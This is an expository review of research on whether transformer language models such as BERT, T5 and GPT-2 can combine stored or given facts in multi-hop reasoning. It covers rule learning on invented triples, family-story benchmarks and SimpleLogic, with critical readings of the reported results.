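Unlike BERTRL, a model with no path in its input has to recall both facts itself. For a query such as "Franklin Roosevelt work at ___", it has to connect Roosevelt to the USA and the USA to Washington before it answers. Researchers call the entity in the middle, here the USA, the bridge. KG-BERT's input also has no path, so any multi-hop inference it makes must use facts stored during training.

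### Six rules, one at a time

Kassner and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on invented triples, so a correct answer could not come from Wikipedia. Every entity and relation was an arbitrary string. They built a separate training set for each of six rules, using 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes. Half the relations followed the rule, and the other half appeared only in random facts.

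For each rule, BERT trained on all the premises and 90% of the conclusions. In the test, BERT received the head and relation of each remaining conclusion and had to predict the tail. If a question had m correct tails, its score was the share of BERT's top m predictions that were correct.

| Rule | Example | Test precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Birds can fly ⇔ birds are able to fly | 98.28 |
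| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle ⇔ Michelle married Barack | 98.40 |
| Inversion | John loves soccer ⇔ soccer thrills John | 87.21 |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal ⇒ a dog has hair | 80.53 |
| Negation | Jupiter is big ⇔ Jupiter is not small | 20.54 |
| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep, and sheep than snails ⇒ leopards are faster than snails | 0.01 |

Composition is the only rule with two premises, and BERT did no better on it than random guessing, which would score about 0.02% with 5,000 entities. BERT reproduced more than 99.9% of the training facts, so forgetting the premises can't explain the failure. Training for longer didn't help.

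Negation was hard because BERT had to learn which of the 1,000 attributes were opposites from few examples of each pair. When Kassner and colleagues cut the number of attributes to 125, precision rose to 91%. Even so, BERT had learned pairs of opposites rather than what "not" means. For attributes that had no opposite, it predicted both a fact and its negation in 38% of cases.

### High scores without the right rule

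BERT scored 98.4% on symmetry because it had learned to treat every relation as symmetric. When the researchers queried random facts in reverse, BERT predicted the original head almost every time, as if "Ann manages Bob" implied that Bob manages Ann.

This was partly because the training data contained no evidence that any relation runs only one way. Kassner and colleagues therefore added relations with many facts such as "Ann manages Bob" and "Bob manages Carl", but no symmetric pairs. BERT memorized these facts but recognized only 14.85% of the held-out facts as non-symmetric.

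Inversion had a similar problem. After BERT learned that "loves" and "thrills" are inverses, it would infer from "John loves soccer" that soccer thrills John, but it might also infer that soccer loves John. When the researchers added facts that showed the difference, precision on the correct inferences fell from 87% to 17%. Those facts also gave each test question a second true answer, which was in BERT's training data, and this may account for some of the drop.

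For link prediction, this kind of error matters as much as failing to learn a rule. A system that reverses every relation adds many false triples to the graph, but it would score nearly perfectly on a test of only true symmetric facts.

Kassner and colleagues also looked for the same rules in BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, after ordinary pre-training on real text. For each relation, they reported results for whichever model was more consistent. When the task was to predict which countries share a border, 152 predictions were consistent with symmetry and two were not. When it was to predict which of two countries is larger, only 54 were consistent and 99 were not, so a model might answer both that Brazil is smaller than Russia and that Russia is smaller than Brazil. Encyclopedias routinely list a country's neighbors but seldom list all the countries smaller than it. The good result on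 borders may therefore come from memorized facts rather than a learned rule, and tests of models trained on real text can't show which.

### Composition or group membership?

BERT did much better at composition when entities came in groups of ten. Suppose the groups are planes, cars and bikes. If every plane is faster than every car, and every car is faster than every bike, then every plane is faster than every bike. Kassner and colleagues also added explicit facts about which entities belonged to the same group. Precision on the held-out conclusions peaked at 76%, and they concluded that BERT can learn two-hop rules if the entities are part of a rich structure.

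The 76% doesn't show that BERT combined two facts. Ten planes and ten bikes give 100 conclusions, and about 90 of them are in the training data. BERT has typically seen that a given plane is faster than nine of the ten bikes. It can get the last one right without using the cars, by learning that the tenth bike belongs with the other nine, which the group facts state directly.

A simple control would delete every fact about the cars and train BERT again. If precision stayed near 76%, BERT would not be combining facts. A stricter test would apply one rule to many sets of groups and hold out all 100 conclusions for some of the sets, so that BERT could reach those conclusions only through the middle group. Kassner and colleagues report neither test.

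The group result still matters for real knowledge graphs, where entities do fall into groups. A model can fill in many missing facts about a bird from what it has stored about other birds. This is useful for link prediction, but it is a one-step generalization from similar entities.

### Which facts get stored

A model can't join two facts unless it has stored both, and BERT stores some facts far more reliably than others. Kassner and colleagues studied this by training a one-layer BERT on 800,000 random facts, more than it could hold. Each fact appeared between 1 and 100 times in the training data. The model recalled about 80% of the facts that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times.

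Failures to recall facts affect two-hop questions more, because each question depends on two facts. If a model recalls each fact with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it recalls both for only 64% of questions. If the probability is 0.3, it recalls both for 9%.

Facts that fit a pattern are much easier to store. In another experiment, the small model perfectly recalled facts shared by a group of entities, like "sparrows can fly" among many similar facts about birds, after seeing each one only once. Its accuracy on exceptions was about 80%. When each exception appeared ten times, the model learned all of them, but its accuracy on the group facts fell to about 90% because it had limited space for both kinds of fact.

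Kassner and colleagues acknowledge that their facts vary less than real text, that each training set contains only one rule, and that they did not systematically vary model or data size. They also note that their data may make rules harder to learn because it lacks clues found in real text, such as which entities belong together. The composition result is therefore evidence about BERT-base and smaller versions trained on sparse data. Later work suggests that the training data mattered a lot.

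### Teaching T5 to walk

In *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models*, Misra, Nogueira dos Santos and Shakeri (2023) trained language models on random walks, which are chains of facts that follow links through a graph, to try to make them better at combining facts stored in their weights. They used versions of the generative model T5 with 770 million and 11 billion parameters.

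They trained T5 on about 95,000 triples from Wikidata, until it could complete 96% of them. Then they froze the model and trained a soft prompt, a series of vectors placed before the input. With this prompt, T5 received a head entity and two relations, such as "David Beckham; daughter; place of birth", and had to write the whole path, including Harper Beckham in the middle and Los Angeles at the end.

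Misra and colleagues used the trained prompt to answer ordinary questions in two ways. Parse-then-Hop uses one soft prompt to turn the question into a head and two relations, and another to generate the path. MixHop trains a single prompt on questions and walks together. The table shows how often the answer to a two-hop question exactly matched the correct one.

| Method | 770 million parameters (%) | 11 billion parameters (%) |
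|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to answer directly, without the added triples | 10.03 | 12.92 |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly, with the added triples | 11.19 | 13.47 |
| MixHop | 6.58 | 23.09 |
| Parse-then-Hop | 8.62 | 29.37 |

Storing the triples barely helped, while training on walks more than doubled the larger model's score. Misra and colleagues attribute the small gain from storing triples to an inability to chain stored facts. But the larger model answered only 43.6% of one-hop questions about the same facts after fine-tuning, even though it could complete nearly all the triples. At that rate, a model that chained perfectly would answer about 19% of two-hop questions if success on the two hops were independent. Much of the failure may therefore occur because the model can't retrieve a fact when the wording changes.

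Parse-then-Hop avoids that problem by converting the question back into the format in which the model stored the facts. The model also writes down the intermediate entity, so it can read "Harper Beckham" as text when it makes the second hop. The fine-tuned models had to give the final answer directly. The 16-point gain is good evidence that the right format and a written step help a model use what it has stored, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate entity.

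Walks didn't help the smaller model beat ordinary fine-tuning. It wrote only 23% of held-out paths correctly, compared with 58% for the larger one.

### Adding up paths

*Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2024) trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on random walks. Every entity and relation had its own new token, so the model could not use their names as clues. The model was tested on ordinary link prediction and did not write out a path.

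They propose that the trained model behaves as if it were adding up evidence from many paths:

S(t | h, r) = Σ w(ρ, r) P(t | h, ρ)

Here ρ is a sequence of relations, such as "neighbor of" followed by "located in". P is the probability that a random walker who starts at h reaches t by following that sequence, and w weights the sequence by how well it supports the relation r. A softmax then turns the scores of all candidate tails into probabilities.

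An example with invented numbers of links is the candidate (Austria, located in, Europe). Austria has ten links, eight of them to neighboring countries, and each neighbor has ten links, including one "located in" link to Europe. The walker reaches Europe by this sequence with probability 8 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.08. If the sequence has a weight of 5, it adds 0.4 to Europe's score. Each extra neighbor in Europe raises the score, whereas BERTRL would count only the best path because it takes the maximum.

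Wang and colleagues estimated the weights from each of two small graphs and compared the resulting probabilities with GPT-2's. GPT-2's predictions were closer to the weighted sum than to a sum that treated all sequences alike, which suggests that it had learned to give better rules more weight. On Countries, which has two relations, GPT-2 became about as accurate as the weighted sum. On UMLS, which has 49, it was more accurate, perhaps because it could also adjust a rule's weight to the entity.

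Matching outputs don't prove that GPT-2 computes this sum, and the researchers call the sum one of many valid explanations. The effect of the training data is easier to interpret. On all five graphs they tried, including FB15k-237 and NELL-995, accuracy generally rose a lot when they trained the model on walks of up to five links instead of single triples. Much longer walks usually lowered accuracy slightly, probably because they contain more irrelevant facts. CoKE, the small transformer from 2019, had shown a similar gain from training on paths.

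A walk also puts the head and tail of a missing fact in the same passage, so GPT-2 could learn that the two entities are associated without storing two separate facts and joining them later. Training on single triples prevents a model from learning the association this way.

In a follow-up, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on single triples only. They generated graphs from hidden rules, held out facts that followed from the training data, and asked the models to pick the right tail entity from ten options. Accuracy improved as the training data included more facts that followed from others by a rule, until extra examples stopped helping. A model apparently needs to see enough examples of a rule's conclusions, along with their premises, to learn the rule.

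Wang and colleagues also found that on a given graph, a model of a certain size did as well as any larger one, and that larger models could overfit if trained too long. The best size grew with a measure of how uncertain a walk through the graph is, at about 124 parameters per bit, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The same formula came close to predicting the best size for FB15k-237. Earlier work put the capacity for storing facts at 2 bits per parameter, but that figure measures a different kind of information, so the two can't be compared directly.

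The nine wrong options in this test were random entities. As with BERTRL's random candidates, a model could rule out many of them because they were the wrong type of entity, so some of its accuracy may not require combining facts.

### The same chain in memory and in the prompt

*ImplicitHop*, the October 2026 benchmark, also tests current open models on longer chains without written reasoning. Detkov and colleagues built single-answer chains of up to six facts from 30 Wikidata relations. They removed chains with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct Wikidata link between two entities that should be connected only through a third.

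When DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron had to recall the facts from memory, their accuracy fell from 37–64% on two-hop questions to at most 12% on questions with four or more hops. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names replacing the real ones, they answered at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly.

Longer chains were hard even with every fact in the prompt. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, and the other two models did no better than chance at six. Accuracy at six hops was higher, between 36% and 71%, when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could also use what they remembered.

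The models did much worse on a second task in *ImplicitHop*, which uses random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes with an average of three links per node. The prompt lists the links, which have no direction or relation names, and the model must name a node exactly one, two or three hops from a starting node. The three main models named a direct neighbor 99 to 100% of the time, but a node two hops away only 9 to 40% of the time. A blind guess at a node two hops away would be right about 14% of the time. Twelve other open models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern.

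| Task | One hop (%) | Two or more hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the nodes at that distance | 43–69 | At most 16 |
| List all of them | 71–100 | At most 12 |

To name a node exactly two hops away in a small random graph, a model has to find the neighbors of a neighbor and then exclude any that also link directly to the start. A Wikidata question names the relation to follow at each step, so the model only has to follow one route. This difference helps explain how the same models can answer every two-hop question about Wikidata and still fail on the random graph.

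Not every language model matches the perfect two-hop scores with facts in the prompt, either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models that had only been pre-trained, with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, although every model retrieved a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time.

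Size is only one obstacle. In earlier work in the same series, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters, smaller than BERT-base, became nearly perfect at multi-hop retrieval after a small change to its design and training on data with plenty of examples. So fine-tuning may be able to teach a model of BERT's size to join facts in its input.

### When memory works, and when it only seems to

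Even the 37 to 64% achieved from memory may overstate how often the models joined two facts. A biography of Steven Spielberg mentions both *Jaws* and his birth year, so a model could associate the film with the year without first recalling its director. Such passages remain in the pre-training text even when direct Wikidata links are removed.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by using invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 such pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer. For another 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in.

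The models recalled the separate facts and could usually answer the two-hop questions if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four did no better than chance. Storing the first fact in earlier Llama layers than the second didn't help, and neither did training Llama to represent the spouse internally.

Llama did answer some questions directly when both facts had appeared together, either in one training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when only the first fact was invented. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught it that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew the real second fact about 65% of the time, so it made the connection in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both facts.

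These successes can't come from remembered answers, because the person didn't exist before fine-tuning. They show that a language model can join two separately learned facts without writing anything down. It is still unclear why Llama could do this with one invented fact but not with two. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents an entity differently when it is an answer than when it is the subject of a question. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to produce "Hay", but the second hop needs "Hay" in a form the model can use to look up a birthplace. Writing the name down solves the problem because the name then becomes part of the model's input.

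### The training examples that two-hop recall needs

Experiments with small GPT-2 models in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* help explain why BERT scored 0.01%. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained the models on single facts and on two-hop questions, and tracked which new questions they could answer. The models first memorized the training data. Next they could answer new two-hop questions that combined facts already seen in other two-hop questions. Much later, they could use a fact as the first hop even if it had never been part of a two-hop question.

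The models could use a fact as the second hop only if some training question had used it in that position. Seeing the fact alone, or as the first hop of another question, wasn't enough. A model trained only on two-hop questions could still learn to answer new combinations, although it took longer.

BERT's training data did not meet this requirement. For each composition example, Kassner and colleagues drew three random entities and generated two premises and one conclusion, so a second premise normally supported only that one conclusion. If the conclusion was in the test set, BERT had never seen a training example that used that fact as a second premise. BERT's task was also harder than GPT-2's, because it had to learn which single relation follows from the two premises. Although BERT differs from GPT-2, it had almost no chance of passing the test by the standard Ye and colleagues found.

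GPT-2 can learn two-hop recall when facts recur in many training questions. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) used 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, with each possible second-hop fact appearing in about ten questions on average, the model answered 99.9% of new questions correctly.

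Learning three-hop questions took ten times the original 20,000 training questions, and learning four-hop questions took a hundred times, or about two million. The main cause was the growth in possible combinations of relations, from 20² = 400 for two hops to 20⁴ = 160,000 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the original 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Teaching two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, cut the requirement for four hops to five times the original amount.

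In the trained four-hop model, early layers found the first intermediate person and later layers found the next ones, so each hop used some of the model's depth. Yao and colleagues also proved that, under some assumptions, the number of layers must grow with the number of hops if the rest of the model stays the same. But with realistic numbers, this bound is too weak to explain the results. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16-bit precision, it requires more than one layer only for chains of over a million hops.

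Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that running the same layers twice is not enough to solve the problem of the second hop, even though it makes a fact stored once available for both lookups. They tested questions whose bridge entity had never served as a bridge in training. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, a model that ran four layers twice, and an earlier improved version of that design each answered at most 1.2% of them correctly.

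Zhang and Chen's own design, Baton, converts the bridge entity back into its input vector between the two passes, much as if the model had written the name and read it again. When they graded only the final answers during training, two versions of Baton answered nearly all the questions. When they graded every token, as is usual for language models, the better version's accuracy peaked at between 50% and 98% in different runs and then fell. It could still recall both facts during the decline, but the second hop stopped working. They didn't test BERT's training method, which grades a random selection of hidden tokens.

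Another proposal changes the training data instead of the model. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Hay" to "Hay", to bring its two roles closer together. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, two-hop recall works with these examples and fails without them. But when *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tried them on GPT-2-like models with no two-hop questions in the training data, accuracy on such questions stayed at zero. This experiment used many relations for the second hop, while the earlier identity-bridge experiments used only one, so the model also had to select the right fact about the bridge entity.

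## Does the reasoning hold for longer chains and differently sampled problems?

A fine-tuned BERT can solve six-step logic problems with over 95% accuracy but do little better than guessing on problems of the same kind generated by another method. Every fact and rule is in the input, so forgetting can't explain the drop. BERT seems to have learned clues that predict the right answer in one set of problems but are less reliable in another.

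Researchers also test whether models trained on short chains can solve longer ones. A model that has learned that a mother's father is a grandfather should be able to reuse that rule in a chain of any length.

### Family stories with up to ten facts

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) tests models on stories about invented families. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, and Boyd takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The model has to name the relation between Brett and Jim. It takes three facts to work out that Brett is Jim's grandfather, and other stories require between two and ten.

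A program generated the families, and crowd workers turned the facts into prose. The names are random, so a model can't answer from memory. Sinha and colleagues also kept a fifth of the wordings and a tenth of the possible combinations of relations out of the training data. Crowd workers with a time limit solved 85% of two-fact stories but only 41% of six-fact ones, while experts with unlimited time solved them all.

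The study compared BERT with a graph attention network (GAT), which received the family relations as a graph instead of a story. After training on stories with two or three facts, GAT answered correctly on all new stories of those lengths, while BERT did so on 37%. Adding an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text in sequence, on top of BERT raised its score to 67%. All the models, including GAT, became less accurate on longer stories.

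The 37% is weak evidence about a fine-tuned BERT, because Sinha and colleagues left BERT's weights unchanged and trained only a small network on top, whereas KG-BERT and BERTRL adjust all of BERT's parameters. The wording of the stories also caused much of the difficulty. The text models performed almost as well as GAT when the same wordings appeared in training and testing, although they still had to combine relations in new ways. BERT's accuracy on stories with irrelevant facts rose from 25% to 61% when plain template sentences replaced the crowd-written prose.

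GAT's accuracy also fell, from 100% to 24%, when the test stories included extra facts that formed a second route between two people on the original chain. The original chain was still there, so a model that had learned the family rules should still have answered correctly. GAT reached 98% once its training data included such stories.

### Networks designed to combine relations

Later networks do much better on long chains when they receive the graph directly. One is the Edge Transformer, from Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*. An ordinary transformer has one vector per token, so Alice's vector has to record both that she is a mother and whose mother she is. The Edge Transformer has a vector for every pair of people. To update the vector for x and y, it considers every possible third person z:

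update(x, y) = Σ over z of α(x, z, y) · v(x, z, y)

Here v combines the vectors for (x, z) and (z, y), and α is an attention weight. If z is x's mother and y is z's mother, then y is x's grandmother, so this z should get a high weight.

Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, propose EpiGNN, which keeps a probability distribution over the possible relations between a starting person and everyone else. Suppose it gives a 0.8 probability that Ann is Tom's parent and 0.2 that she is his aunt. If the next link leads to Ann's child, that child is Tom's sibling with probability 0.8 and his cousin with probability 0.2. In general,

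pₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ rⱼ aᵢⱼₖ

where fᵢ is the probability of relation i so far, rⱼ is the probability that the next link is relation j, and aᵢⱼₖ is the probability that the two combine into relation k. (The real model learns abstract relations, not named ones like "parent".)

EpiGNN also works through the chain from both ends. A model that only works forward may have to pass through a relation, such as "great-cousin", that was not in its training data, while another order may avoid it. Accuracy on ten-fact chains fell from 99% to 82% when EpiGNN used only the forward direction, and to 30% when the vectors were not required to be probability distributions.

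Khalid and Schockaert compare several systems trained on chains of two to four facts. R5 learns explicit rules, and NBFNet is the graph network that does well on link-prediction benchmarks.

| System | 5 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts | 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiGNN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| R5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Edge Transformer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GAT | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
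| NBFNet | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

A network can learn rules about family relationships from short chains and apply them to much longer ones, but most of the standard designs don't. These networks don't have to interpret a story, so their scores aren't comparable with BERT's.

### Rules written out in English

In CLUTRR, a model has to learn the rules from examples, whereas *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) puts them in the input. In a typical problem, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, and the model has to decide whether Bob is green. Showing that he is takes two steps. Anything that doesn't follow from the text counts as false. Each problem has its own random facts and rules, so memorizing rules from training doesn't help.

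Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on problems up to a set depth, meaning the number of steps in the proof. This table shows its accuracy on deeper problems:

| Deepest training problems | Depth 2 (%) | Depth 3 (%) | Depth 4 (%) | Depth 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 steps | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 steps | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

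Training on three-step problems was enough for near-perfect accuracy on five-step ones. BERT did nearly as well, scoring 95.3% on a test set with problems of up to five steps after training on problems of up to three.

The scores fall below 50% because most of the deep questions are true, and a model trained on shallow problems tends to answer "false" when it can't easily derive a statement. The same imbalance would raise the score of a model that tended to answer "true".

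Clark and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time to see which ones RoBERTa depended on, and found that it was mostly sensitive to the right facts. Deleting a sentence that the proof needs should change the answer from true to false. RoBERTa's answer changed in 81% of these cases, but in the other 19% it still accepted a conclusion that no longer followed. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, its answer correctly stayed the same over 99% of the time.

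The trained models also did poorly on some types of question. On a hand-written set of 12 rules about electrical circuits, the model trained on problems of up to five steps scored 76.7%, while the one trained on one-step problems scored 97.5%. Almost all the errors by models trained on problems with more steps involved a type of question that was rare in their generated training data. Clark and colleagues leave open whether their models reason, and claim only that the models reliably reproduce a formal reasoner's answers.

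### SimpleLogic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested that claim with a simpler set of problems called SimpleLogic. All the facts are about Alice and use adjectives from a fixed list of 150. A rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, which makes it a Horn rule, and every rule follows the same sentence template. The words' meanings are irrelevant. Here is a small problem of this kind:

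- Facts: Alice is tired. Alice is hungry.
- Rules: If tired and hungry, then grumpy. If grumpy, then rude. If rude and careless, then clumsy.
- Query: Is Alice rude?

A standard method called forward chaining solves it in rounds. Each round checks every rule and adds the conclusions whose conditions are all proved:

1. "Tired" and "hungry" are facts, so add "grumpy".
2. "Grumpy" is now proved, so add "rude".
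3. "Careless" is not proved, so there is nothing to add, and the method stops.

The answer is true, at a depth of two. If the query had been "clumsy", the answer would have been false.

### Why BERT could solve these problems

Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers and the right parameters can solve every SimpleLogic problem of up to n − 2 steps. For BERT-base, which has 12 layers, the limit in this proof is ten steps. The proof gives the parameters explicitly. The first layer rearranges the text so that each rule is held in a single vector, and later layers each carry out one round of forward chaining.

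The vector for a rule has four parts, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each part contains a code for the adjective and a number for whether it is proved. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, dummy conditions that are always true fill the gaps. A round then has two stages:

- **Attention.** Each condition finds a conclusion elsewhere with the same code and copies its truth value. The copy is slightly inexact, landing between 0.8 and 1 for a proved adjective and between 0 and 0.2 for an unproved one.
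- **Checking the rule.** The layer adds the three values to get a sum s, then computes 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions are proved, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the conclusion counts as proved. If any condition is unproved, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Zhang and colleagues built this network and confirmed that it solved every problem of up to ten steps.

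The proof implies that if a trained BERT fails on six-step problems, the reason isn't a lack of capacity. It doesn't show that ten steps is BERT-base's limit, or that training would produce these parameters.

### The same problems, sampled differently

Zhang and colleagues generated training problems in two ways. In the rule-first method, they drew facts and rules at random and then worked out which adjectives followed. In the label-first method, they decided at random which adjectives would be true and then drew facts and rules consistent with that choice. Each method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but some problems are more likely under one than under the other.

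They fine-tuned BERT-base on problems from each method, with 560,000 examples per method split across training, validation and testing. The table shows accuracy by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 1 step (%) | 3 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) | 6 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
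| Label-first | Rule-first | 66.9 | 54.2 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-first, with more alternative proofs | 97.2 | 80.3 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

BERT did well on new problems only when they were sampled the same way as its training data. Training on problems from both sampling methods didn't solve this. BERT's accuracy still dropped to 55.2% on six-step problems when the researchers slightly changed the label-first method so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs. Forward chaining would solve all of the test problems, so BERT can't have learned it or anything equivalent.

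The failures weren't confined to deep problems. The model trained on label-first data got a third of one-step rule-first problems wrong.

### Counting rules instead of applying them

One clue that BERT used was the number of rules in a problem. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so a random query is more likely to be true when there are more rules. In the rule-first data, the answer was true for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. A model could do better than guessing by answering "true" whenever the input was long.

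The number of facts is a similar clue. So is the average number of conditions per rule, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. How strongly each clue predicts the answer depends on how the problems were made, so a model that learned these relationships from one source will make mistakes on problems from another.

To test whether BERT used the rule count, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rule-first data with answers evenly split at each count up to 80. The original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this balanced version. A new model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step label-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the original.

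So the rule count mattered, but removing it recovered only 11 of the 38 points BERT had lost between the two sources. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the rest to other clues, but they didn't remove any others to check.

### Why the clues are hard to remove

Balancing the data means throwing examples away, and the cost grows quickly. If a share p of the problems with some feature are true, only 1 − p are false. To end up with N balanced examples, half of them false, the number of problems to generate is at least k × N, where

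k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

Zhang and colleagues give figures for one group of problems as they combine clues:

| Features of the problem | Share true | Times more data needed (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.5 |
| Also an average of 2.65 to 2.75 on a measure of rule length | 0.975 | 20.0 |
| Also 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 |

These three clues are simple, and a neural network could pick up others that nobody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues is infeasible.

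Their calculation assumes that researchers generate problems at random and discard the surplus. Generating matched pairs might take less computation. For example, replacing the fact "Alice is hungry" with "Alice is tall" makes "rude" unprovable in the problem above, but leaves the number of facts and rules unchanged. Training on many such pairs would make those counts useless as clues. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, and the pairs might contain subtler clues.

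György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that the difficulty is general. Suppose a model has to learn whether one 20-digit binary number is greater than another, but might instead learn "greater than or equal to". The two rules differ only when the numbers are identical, which happens about once in a million random pairs, so a model that learned the wrong rule could still score almost perfectly on random tests. György and colleagues proved that with fewer than about 524,000 random examples, any learning method has at least a one-in-four chance of failing on one of the two rules.

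György and colleagues show that 82 carefully chosen examples would be enough in this case for a simple type of classifier, though they don't expect so few to work for a neural network. They also cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, who started with a transformer that solved a logic task perfectly and found that ordinary training could make it worse.

*Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion to Zhang and colleagues using different problems. The models learned to recognize problems whose proofs resembled those in training. But when the researchers built the training data around hard patterns, RoBERTa trained on chains of two to six links did just as well on chains of up to ten. Other models trained on the same data failed.

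### Composition without fine-tuning

All the models above were trained on the task. *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested 29 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, without training them on its tasks. One task gave the ages of three people, such as 21, 15 and 19, and asked whether the first, second or third was the oldest. Always choosing the most common answer would score 34%.

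| Model | Two ages, no fine-tuning (%) | Three ages, no fine-tuning (%) | Three ages, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 49.4 | 33.2 | 86.0 |
| BERT-large | 50.6 | 33.8 | 99.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.6 | 28.0 | 100.0 |

Lialin and colleagues conclude that models can't learn this kind of composition from existing pre-training methods. BERT failed at the simpler step of comparing two ages. RoBERTa is a better example, since it could compare two ages but couldn't find the oldest of three. The format, in which "first" refers to a position in the sentence, may also have contributed to RoBERTa's failure.

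Fine-tuning removed most of the difficulty. The models may already have had the ability and needed to learn the format, or they may have learned the task from the new examples. Either way, poor performance before fine-tuning doesn't show what a fine-tuned system like BERTRL can do.

### What this suggests about path-reading models

The experiments with logic problems and family stories don't test knowledge-graph systems directly, so applying their findings to those systems is an inference. BERTRL reads paths of at most three links, the length of the easier stories in CLUTRR, so its results can't show whether it would handle chains of six or ten links.

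In the standard inductive test, the training and test graphs also differ less than they seem to. They contain different entities, but both are sampled from the same original graph in the same way. This is similar to training a model on rule-first problems and testing it on more of them. Clues that work in one graph, such as how close two entities are, probably work in the other.

The results for EpiGNN and NBFNet support this reading, because the two models score similarly on link prediction but very differently on long chains. With 50 random wrong candidates, EpiGNN averages 93.6% Hits@10 on the four inductive Freebase datasets and NBFNet averages 92.4%. On WordNet, NBFNet leads by 90.9% to 87.1%. On ten-fact chains in CLUTRR, however, EpiGNN scores 98% and NBFNet 53%. Khalid and Schockaert point out that the link-prediction benchmarks use chains of the same length in training and testing.

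Using clues is less of a fault in link prediction than in logic, because facts about the world have exceptions and a system that fills gaps in a graph should use whatever makes a fact more likely. But a high score can't show that the system applies rules. Zha and colleagues don't report two experiments with BERTRL that would provide more evidence. One is to train it on paths of up to two links and test it on facts that need three. The other is to train it on graphs sampled in one way and test it on graphs sampled in another.

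### Models that write out their steps

BERT has to finish its reasoning in a fixed number of layers. A model that writes out its steps can start each step from the conclusion it has just written, so a longer chain needs more text instead of more layers.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained transformers to follow chains in this way, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The models learned to follow the chain one link at a time, which is the kind of general procedure that BERT failed to learn in SimpleLogic. They then solved every test problem, including some more complex than any in training, though this result depends on having some simple examples in the training data.

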